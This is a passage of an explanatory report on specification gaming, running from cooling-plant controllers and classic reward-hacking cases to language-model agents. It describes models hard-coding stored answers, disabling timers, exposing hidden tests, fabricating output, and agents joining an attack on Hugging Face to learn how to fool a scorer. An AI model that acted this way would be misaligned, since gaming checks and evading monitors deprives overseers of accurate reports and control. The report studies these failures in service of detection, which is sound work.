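These percentages can't be ranked against each other because Meta's 20% is a share of supply-fan energy, Luo and colleagues' 9% and 13% are shares of chiller-plant energy, and Google's 30% is an improvement in energy per ton. None of the accounts describes a controller that damaged equipment or made people uncomfortable by exploiting its score. But a company has little incentive to publish such a case, and a faulty sensor could keep it from noticing one.

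A more recent hotel system shows designers trying to remove an exploit before the controller takes over. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, designed a controller that decides how far to open the valves that supply chilled water to air-handling equipment. Part of its reward depends on how the energy used, E, compares with a target, T:

- If E is at or above T, the energy score is −α(E − T).
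- If E is below T, the energy score is β(T − E).

Ali and colleagues set β to 0, so using less energy than the target earns no extra reward. They explain that with a positive β, a closed valve could earn reward "while comfort collapses". The comfort score has a minimum of −1 and a weight of 0.4, so discomfort can reduce the reward by at most 0.4 at any step. The energy score has a weight of 0.6, so if β(T − E) exceeded two-thirds, the controller would gain more from the unused energy than it could lose by leaving guests too hot.

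Setting β to 0 prevents this, but the comfort score still stops falling once the room is 2°C from its target. Beyond that point, making a hot room slightly cooler doesn't raise the score, while opening the valve still lowers the reward. The reward that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote for DCoPilot flattens in the same way. In one of Ali and colleagues' simulated experiments, the room was more than 2°C from its target for between 11% and 51% of the controller's steps.

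A more basic fault in their first simulator was that it showed energy use falling as the valve opened on 26 of 45 units, when the building's records showed it rising. The simulator made predictions by looking up similar moments in those records. A controller trained in it could have learned to waste energy while its simulated score improved. The researchers first forced simulated energy use to rise as the valve opened, and later replaced the simulator with learning directly from recorded data.

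The first version of the controller has been giving advice for 104 units in a hotel since 19 September 2026, but the advice isn't applied. Ali and colleagues say they have not yet shown that the controller improves comfort or saves energy in a real building. The hotel's energy meter needs repair, so the live system can't yet measure the energy use that its reward is supposed to reduce.

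## Specification gaming outside cooling and how it grows with ability

Companies that have put learned controllers into cooling plants have not described any controller gaming its score, but researchers have recorded many such cases elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 by April 2020. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), the post that launched the collection, asked readers for behaviour that was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The list therefore shows how systems game their objectives but not how often, because it leaves out runs where nothing odd happened.

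### A boat, a block, a hand and a circuit

Most people take the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The program they trained found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. Leaving the lagoon to finish the race would have lowered its score.

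Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a case of reward shaping, which gives a learner small rewards on the way to a goal that is hard to reach by chance. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best. Designers can avoid this by making the learner lose as much by going back as it gained by going forward, so that going in a circle earns nothing. By analogy, a cooling controller that earned points each time it brought a hot room back to target could earn more by letting the room overheat again.

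The block case comes from a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues, who wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot wasn't touching the block. The robot flipped the red block over instead. If the blocks were the same size, this raised the bottom face about as high as stacking would have, without the difficult step of lifting and placing the block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, and a designer can easily forget one of these conditions. Similarly, a cooling controller rewarded for cool air coming back from the servers could blow cold air straight into the return duct.

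The robot hand's faulty score came from a trained model rather than a hand-written formula. Christiano and colleagues (2017) had people judge a simulated hand's attempts to grasp an object, then trained a reward model, a program that predicts such judgments, to supply the score. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluator as if it was grasping. The evaluator's approval then taught the reward model to score this position highly. The hand didn't need any notion of a person watching, because trial and error favours whatever position people rate highly. Under the test Everitt and colleagues proposed, this is arguably tampering, like holding a picture in front of a camera. Similarly, if managers rated a cooling controller from a dashboard with one thermometer per room, training on their ratings could teach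 it to cool only the air around the thermometers.

The oldest of the four cases used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a set of designs and keeps the ones that score best, rather than reinforcement learning. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, applied the algorithm to real electronic hardware. Skalse and colleagues report that the circuit was supposed to contain an oscillator, which produces a regular signal of its own, but instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), the researchers found after exhaustive testing that a long track on the circuit board had acted as the antenna. Presumably the circuit scored well because a received signal counted as much as a generated one, and it would have failed in a room without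 computers. By analogy, a cooling controller could meet its temperature target by drawing cold air from a neighbouring room that is cooled at someone else's expense.

For Bird and Layzell, who were interested in how new sensors evolve, the radio was a discovery, but an engineer who needed an oscillator would have thrown it away. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar comparison between the flipped block and a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts and proved pivotal in the game. In both cases, a search found something its designers hadn't thought of, and Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to tell the good surprises from the bad. The Iowa operators had the same difficulty when they thought Google's software had learned the wrong thing.

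### Testing stronger and weaker agents

Krakovna and colleagues also argue that better algorithms make exact specification more important. A very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one may stay closer to what the designer wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea in four simulators in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on them, and judged the agents by a true reward paired with each proxy.

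Their proxies have three sorts of fault. In *misweighting*, the proxy counts the right things but gives one of them too much or too little weight. In an *ontological* fault, it uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as using average speed to stand for short journey times. In a fault of *scope*, it measures too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds on its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

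Pan and colleagues tested the effect of ability mainly by varying the size of the neural network. They changed its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table lists their conclusions.

| Simulator | What was wrong with the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
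| Traffic | Average speed replaced travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid (video game) | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaced cost | Yes | No |

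They then checked three other kinds of ability, each in one simulator. In the traffic simulator, they varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's acceleration commands. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, they tested more of the population for infection, which gave the agent better information. The proxy reward again stayed about level, and the true reward fell slightly.

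In River Raid, when training ran longer with the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. Yet the table lists this proxy as harmless. A proxy can evidently be harmless when networks get larger but harmful when training runs longer, so a "No" in the table is less reassuring than it looks.

### Why the change can be sudden

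In four of the nine tasks, the true reward fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing. The clearest example is the traffic simulator, in which the agent drives a few cars joining a highway full of simulated human drivers. The true reward favours short journeys, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, slowing the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

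An invented example shows why stopping scores higher. Suppose that twenty cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and that one more car merging would slow all twenty-one to 28. If that car stops instead, the twenty continue at 30 and the average over all twenty-one is 28.6, so the proxy improves even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

Pan and colleagues report the jump without explaining its mechanism, but a likely reason is that partly adopting the new strategy doesn't raise the reward. A car that waits before merging lowers the average speed while it stands still, and then slows the traffic anyway. A learner that improves in small steps would therefore tend to keep merging until it could find and sustain the other strategy.

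Smaller agents give little warning of how larger ones will behave. An engineer who tested several small networks on the traffic task would have seen cars merge competently each time, and might have concluded that a larger network would do better. Pan and colleagues say that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety, and they tested some automatic detectors for aberrant policies.

Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward doesn't help much either. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of each agent, once very early in training and once at its highest proxy reward. It was lower in the trained agents but usually still strongly positive, even where reward hacking had occurred. It was negative only in the task that replaced travel time with average speed. An operator who found a good fit between past temperature readings and server health would be relying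 on the same sort of evidence.

### How bad the outcomes were

Whether the true reward fell depends on how Pan and colleagues defined it, and two of their choices are debatable. One is in the epidemic simulator, where the agent tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules. Larger networks tightened the rules sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. Many health officials would call that good policy, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the political damage of imposing restrictions before the public can see a reason for them.

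In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy was a medical measure of risk, and the true reward was the patient's expected costs. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. A patient who can't afford the extra insulin has reason to object to it, but many others would prefer the lower risk.

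Greater ability can also raise the true reward, as it did in the game River Raid. One proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score, which mostly comes from destroying enemies. Agents with larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so the true reward rose with the proxy. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running, which let them survive without shooting or moving forward.

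Pan and colleagues graph their rewards without listing the values. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, later trained new agents in three of the same simulators and reported the true reward each one earned. The values below are medians of five training runs. All are negative, so values nearer zero are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Simulator | Ordinary policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
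|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The ordinary policy in traffic imitates human drivers, and optimising average speed made the outcome 25 times worse than theirs. In the other two simulators, optimising the proxy also did much worse than the ordinary policy. These results confirm that the proxies can do serious damage, but they don't show whether stronger agents do more of it, because Laidlaw and colleagues varied how closely training held an agent to the ordinary policy, not how capable it was. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same three simulators and describes the same blocked slip road.

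Both later papers reverse the roles in the glucose task, making the patient's health the true reward and cost the proxy. That is a more natural reading of what a doctor wants, and it removes one of Pan and colleagues' odder results. Because of this change, the glucose figures in the table are not a repeat of the original experiment.

We also can't infer how likely a new proxy is to fail from five failures out of nine, because Pan and colleagues wrote their proxies to be faulty. When Karwowski and colleagues blended in random rewards instead, the true reward rose and then fell in about a fifth of their experiments. The link between ability and harm is well supported for a few badly chosen proxies, but much less certain as a general law.

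### Why almost any proxy could mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies could never mislead an optimiser. They proved, as described earlier, that when policies can choose actions at random, a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

A room with three possible temperatures shows how strict this is. The proxy is the thermostat reward described earlier, which is 1 within two degrees of the 22°C target and 0 outside that range. The true values are invented.

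| Policy | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22°C | 1 | 1.0 |
| Always 24°C | 1 | 0.4 |
| Always 25°C | 0 | 0.2 |
| Each day 22°C or 25°C, at random | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With only the first three policies, the proxy is safe. It gives 22°C and 24°C the same reward, but it never gives the worse of two temperatures a higher reward. Adding the fourth policy makes it unsafe, because moving from the random policy to a steady 24°C doubles the proxy reward but lowers the true reward from 0.6 to 0.4.

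The same argument works in general for policies of this kind. Every policy scores the same as some mixture of the best and worst policies. By the true reward, a steady 24°C scores the same as a mixture with 25% of the best policy, but by the proxy it scores the same as one with 100%. Any mixture in between, such as the half-and-half one in the table, is better than 24°C by the true reward and worse by the proxy. The two measures avoid such disagreements only if they match every policy to the same mixture, and then they rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues reach the same result, with a longer proof, for policies that make a fresh random choice at each step.

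The theorem still holds if we ignore bad policies, which a decent learning algorithm won't end up with, and consider only those that score close to the maximum on the proxy. It also holds for policies that are almost free of randomness. It fails for any finite list of policies that differ in what they do, where there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true ranking. But the proxy the designer chose may still be hackable.

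Whether simplifying a reward is safe can depend on quite small differences in the true values. In the cleaning-robot example, suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy values each at 1. The proxy then never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

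Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". A proxy can fail it by undervaluing some excellent behaviour that no training run would ever find. The proxy in the temperature table also fails, though a controller that maximises it may well settle at 22°C. *Correlated Proxies* rejects the definition as too restrictive to be useful and instead compares the optimised policy with an ordinary one, which is closer to what a plant operator needs to know. The theorem is still useful because it shows that a designer cannot be certain a simplified reward is safe without examining what the system will do.

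### When leaving something out ends in loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, make a stronger claim about a narrower class of proxies. Skalse and colleagues show that a wrong turn exists, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which an optimiser is bound to take it. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better.
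- The proxy counts only some of them, and it too always rises when one of those increases.
- Every attribute uses up a shared, limited resource, so at some point more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimiser keeps improving the proxy, step by step, towards the highest value it can reach.

So if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were any higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase something the proxy measures, and score higher.

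Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, with 5 of each. The proxy is still improving, so the system continues. It stops with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, a total of about 14.1, lower than at the start.

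Driving an omitted attribute to its lowest value can be the right decision, for example if each unit given up always yields one unit of something twice as valuable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness*, which roughly requires that a change continued in any direction eventually either runs out of resources or pushes overall value below any given level. This usually holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of an attribute adds less value for the resources it takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy can make people worse off without limit, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on the algorithm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimises.

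The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, the true value is the sum of two features, x and y, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The proxy counts only x, which can never exceed about 4.32, however much of y the optimiser gives up.

| Start (x, y) | Lowest possible y | Value at start | Value at end |
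|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 0 | 6 | 4.25 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 2, 2 | −10 | 4 | −5.68 |

Compactness holds in all three rows, but people end up slightly better off in the middle one. Compactness doesn't guarantee harm, because the result also depends on the starting point and on how far the omitted feature can fall. The last row, which extends Neth's example to a lower floor, shows the loss that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have in mind. The model machine room had a similar floor because its plant couldn't cool below 12°C, which limited the waste to about $25,000 a year.

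Compactness is too strong because it excludes any scale of value with a worst possible level. On such a scale, a change can use fewer and fewer resources for ever without pushing value below that level, so the condition fails. But an optimiser can still do harm there. When Neth rescales his example so that value can't fall below zero, maximising x still leads to the same lopsided corner.

He suggests two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every state where true value is highest, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't reach the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing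 would.

Assuming Actual Balance means assuming much of the conclusion, since the loss follows in one step once the earlier result shows that every omitted feature falls to its minimum. But an operator can check Actual Balance without measuring value on any scale. For a controller that counts only energy, the operator would ask whether any saving could make up for the servers being as unreliable as possible. If none could, Actual Balance holds for reliability, and the model predicts a loss as long as saving energy competes with keeping the servers reliable.

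The model doesn't predict when harm will begin. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results describe where optimisation ends, and Neth notes that his do too, because predicting its speed requires further assumptions about the path. A cooling controller with such a proxy might start to do harm within a week, or it might still be improving outcomes when the plant closes.

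## Language-model agents that pursue the score

The program that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners had no concept of a race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, argues that this kind of ignorance could explain the older cases of reward hacking but not the newer ones. A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text, can usually describe what its users want and which shortcuts they would object to.

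A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools that let it do things like run commands and edit files. It can reason in writing about how someone will score the result, and if the scoring program is on the same computer, the agent may be able to read or change it. A cooling controller aims cold air at a thermometer only if it happens to discover through trial and error that this works, whereas an agent may only need to edit a file to tamper with its score.

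### Gaming in training and gaming during a task

Training can reinforce a habit that scores well even if the model never reasons about the score, as with the simulated robot hand. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an example from OpenAI. The company had trained a reward model to favour a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures, and OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, which strengthened the habit.

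Unlike a score during training, a score on a later test doesn't change the model. METR points out that the models it tests receive no reward for their scores, and it interprets their cheating as a habit learned in training on similar tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner looked for this link directly in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to complete several short tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. A simple program checked only that every task had an answer in the right format. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another setting, a sales assistant could reach its quarterly quota only by recording invalid sales.

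They compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was a further-trained version of the first, and that training included reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. For example, if the first model gamed 10% of the time, the second would do so between 13% and 27% of the time. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the three coding settings and by 43% in the other five.

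Some of this increase may reflect ability, since the earlier models had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings and a model has to reach the loophole before it can use it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had been rewarded for similar exploits in training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

Letting models reason more had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both settings gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, so written reasoning can't be the whole cause.

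### Telling the model not to cheat

METR found its clearest examples in o3, an OpenAI model. One task was to write a fast program for a numerical calculation. The scorer had already computed the correct answer to compare with the program's output, so o3 wrote a program that found the stored answer and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, which made the program seem almost infinitely fast.

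On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On the AI research tasks in RE-Bench, it cheated in about 30%, more than 43 times the HCAST rate, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher because o3 could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which made the function easier to get round and may have led o3 to try. But the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different software to connect the model to its tools, and no experiment separated the effects of these differences.

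METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program was what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploit was acceptable. An answer given afterwards is weak evidence of what the model considered when it made the plan. Its written reasoning is better evidence, and METR found explicit discussion of the exploits there.

METR added different sentences to the prompt for one RE-Bench task and ran each version 20 times to see whether plainer instructions would help. Rogero reproduces the results.

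| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each version was run 20 times, so a single run changes its rate by five percentage points. Most of these differences could therefore be chance, and the table doesn't show that asking for intended methods backfires. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

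Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success with more specific instructions, which named the exact exploit to avoid in each setting. Gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting, but only slightly in the two settings where models had to write code that passed a faulty test. METR's task also involved coding, so the two studies agree more than they first seem to. In practice, a user often can't name the exploit in advance.

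When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, made-up answers to the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where they fell to 7%. A similar option reduced gaming less in the coding settings. Much of the gaming in the empty-file task may therefore have come from instructions that seemed to demand an answer, which prompt writers can fix.

People seem to cheat less than the models on the same tasks. METR paid people according to their scores and knows of only one who used the kind of exploit the models used. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

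### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

A year later, models were cheating often enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements. This is an estimate of a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate comes from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

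In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. Some of Sol's submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
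|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts twenty long tasks, solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the eight attempts are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the three ways of counting could put it below, above or at the length of these tasks, respectively.

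Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures assumes that it would have failed them all without cheating, which makes the estimate too low if some of the shortcuts replaced work it could have done. Discarding them assumes that cheating was unrelated to difficulty. That is doubtful, because Rogero cites a benchmark in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, discarding those attempts removed mostly ones it would have failed, and the estimate of 71 hours is too high.

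METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far longer than tasks that take a person a day. METR judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

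### Newer counts, and whether abler models cheat more

Rogero collects several other measurements from 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. The software company Cursor had another model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard coding test, and concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Transluce, a research group, searched coding sessions with real users for models that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

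These percentages don't form a trend. They come from different tasks, with different definitions of cheating, and some of the judges were themselves language models.

Direct comparisons of stronger and weaker models also give conflicting results. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheated more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark found the same general pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less. Pan and colleagues' small agents sometimes switched abruptly to gaming as their networks grew, but no simple relationship between capability and gaming has emerged for language models. One reason may be that developers train language models both to score well and to follow instructions, and the balance varies between companies.

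### What else a model learns

Reward hacking in training might also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a November 2025 study, which Rogero summarises, Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human judgments of its answers removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

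The result doesn't seem to hold for every kind of training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to exploit its scores, and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks, but didn't become deceptive or hostile more generally. This may be because the model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, whereas Anthropic had combined reinforcement learning in its real coding environments with training on documents written for the experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the same question at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code and trained models, so outsiders can now test such explanations.

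A narrower possibility is that training makes a model favour whatever the grader rewards, even when it has reason to think people want something else. OpenAI and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, examined this in o3. According to Rogero, they used extra training to give the model beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then tested it in cases where the two conflicted. o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and this tendency grew over its original training. Unlike the goblin habit, this behaviour depended on what the model believed would score well.

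In the most serious recorded incident, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that in their written reasoning, the agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) notes that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

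### Language models as cooling controllers

Language models have also begun to control cooling, though so far mainly in simulation. In DCoPilot, a language model wrote the reward for other controllers, whereas in *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) a language model chooses the settings itself. LC-Opt is a benchmark built on a detailed simulation of the liquid cooling for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

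In each cabinet, coolant flows through separate branches to groups of servers called blades. The blade controller sets the coolant's temperature, its flow rate and how the valves divide it between the branches. The tower controller sets the temperature of the water returning from the cooling towers. The tower controller's reward is the negative of the towers' power use. The blade controller's reward is the negative of the blades' temperatures, which has the same form as −T in the machine room.

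Naug and colleagues judge the results partly by a different measure, the percentage of time that blade temperatures stay between 20 and 40°C. Because of the lower limit, a controller can't raise this percentage by chilling idle blades. They first trained ordinary reinforcement-learning controllers with PPO and SAC, the two algorithms from the heat-pump study, and compared them with conventional rules.

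| Tower control | Blade control | Time in range | Tower power | Tower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Rules | 76.9% | 237 kW | 360 |
| PPO | Rules | 79.2% | 246 kW | 352 |
| SAC | Rules | 44.6% | 208 kW | 393 |
| PPO | PPO (best version) | 95.6% | 207 kW | 396 |

The rewards are positive although the printed formula can only give negative numbers, so the code presumably shifts or rescales them.

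The third row fits the definition of drift. The SAC tower controller earned more reward than the rules and cut tower power by 12%, but the share of time the blades were in range fell from 77% to 45%. The blade controller's average reward, which falls as the blades warm, dropped from 1,697 to 1,387, so the blades had evidently become too hot. This didn't reduce the tower controller's reward, which doesn't include blade temperatures.

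Naug and colleagues don't comment on this row or call it gaming. They give one figure for each arrangement, with no measure of spread, and the PPO tower controller did nothing similar with the same reward, so the result may not be typical. Saving power also didn't require worse temperatures, since the last row has slightly lower tower power and far better temperatures. Still, this simulated cooling controller, which involved no language model, improved its proxy while server temperatures got much worse.

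Naug and colleagues recorded what the trained PPO controllers did in many situations, then trained language models to do the same. The models learned by imitation rather than from the reward, so their training didn't directly favour exploits, but they could have copied any that the controllers had found. The best model, a version of Qwen, achieved lower average blade temperatures and lower tower power than the controllers it had copied. A lower average isn't necessarily better for the servers, and this comparison, unlike the earlier one, doesn't include the time spent in range.

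Naug and colleagues also wanted language models to explain control decisions to operators. In one example, the three blade groups were at about 42, 41 and 38°C, and the trained controller set the coolant to 40.95, apparently in degrees Celsius. The language model's explanation was that the controller was saving energy because temperatures were within tolerable bounds. But two of the three groups were above the benchmark's limit of 40°C, and coolant that warm couldn't have brought them below it. The human reviewer accepted this part of the explanation and criticised only what it left out. An operator who relied on the explanation would have missed the problem. The coolant setting isn't an exploit, though, because the blade controller loses reward when the blades warm up.

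Naug and colleagues report no case of a language model gaming its score in LC-Opt, but this is one simulated benchmark, and they don't describe a test designed to provoke gaming. METR's cheating rates don't show how often this would happen in LC-Opt, because METR's coding agents could run programs and sometimes read the scorer, whereas the LC-Opt controller in the printed example receives six temperature and power readings and returns five settings. Naug and colleagues also propose a wider system that would give language models more access. Its agents would include one that manages the control parameters and another that monitors the other agents' performance.

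## How drift is noticed

The LC-Opt tower controller scored well on its reward while letting the blades overheat. The overheating is visible only because Naug and colleagues also recorded how long the blades stayed between 20 and 40°C.

A reward curve plots only the proxy, so it can rise even when the controller no longer does what its designers intended. In the machine room with a reward of −T, cooling from 33 to 27°C protects the servers and cooling from 18 to 12°C puts them at risk, yet each raises the reward by six points. A sudden jump might mean that the controller has found an exploit or that it has learned something useful. Watching for jumps would also probably miss most cases. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) found that reward hacking in games and other simulated tasks set in gradually in 67% of cases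 and suddenly in 24%.

### Measures kept out of the reward

Operators can record something they care about but leave it out of the reward, so that the controller isn't directly rewarded for making it look good. Each such measure covers a particular kind of failure.

| Measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing work completed | Cooling the room by delaying jobs | Delays when demand is low anyway |
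| Humidity | Overcooling that brings air close to condensation | Damp air in a corner with no sensor |
| Compressor starts | Rapid switching | A compressor at near-zero output that counts as running |
| Total site energy | Savings that reappear as server-fan power | Waste on a mild day or under a light load |

Total site energy is the broadest of these but also the noisiest. In the earlier server-fan example, the site's power rose by only 0.8%. If daily energy use varied by 5% for reasons the operators couldn't explain, they would need nearly 300 days under each controller to distinguish that rise from chance at the usual statistical standard. If correcting for weather and workload cut the variation to 2%, they would need about 46 days under each.

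A measure can also become less useful without being part of the reward. If a humidity sensor sits beside the thermometer that supplies the reward, a controller that chills the air around the thermometer also distorts the humidity reading. Something similar can happen with language models. The post *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, on the forum LessWrong, describes preliminary experiments that combined a language model that watched for bad behaviour with a probe that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Training against either one sometimes made the other less accurate.

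Held-out measures also raise false alarms. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding models problems that were easy to cheat on, for instance by storing the expected answers, and kept some of the tests hidden. The paper describes honest attempts that worked only on the visible cases, so they passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, as a cheating program would. Some models also cheated and still failed the visible tests, so inspecting only high scorers would have missed them. Similarly, in a plant, a wet week can raise humidity even under a good controller, and a controller can be exploiting its reward on a day when it scores badly.

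### Checking the readings against physics

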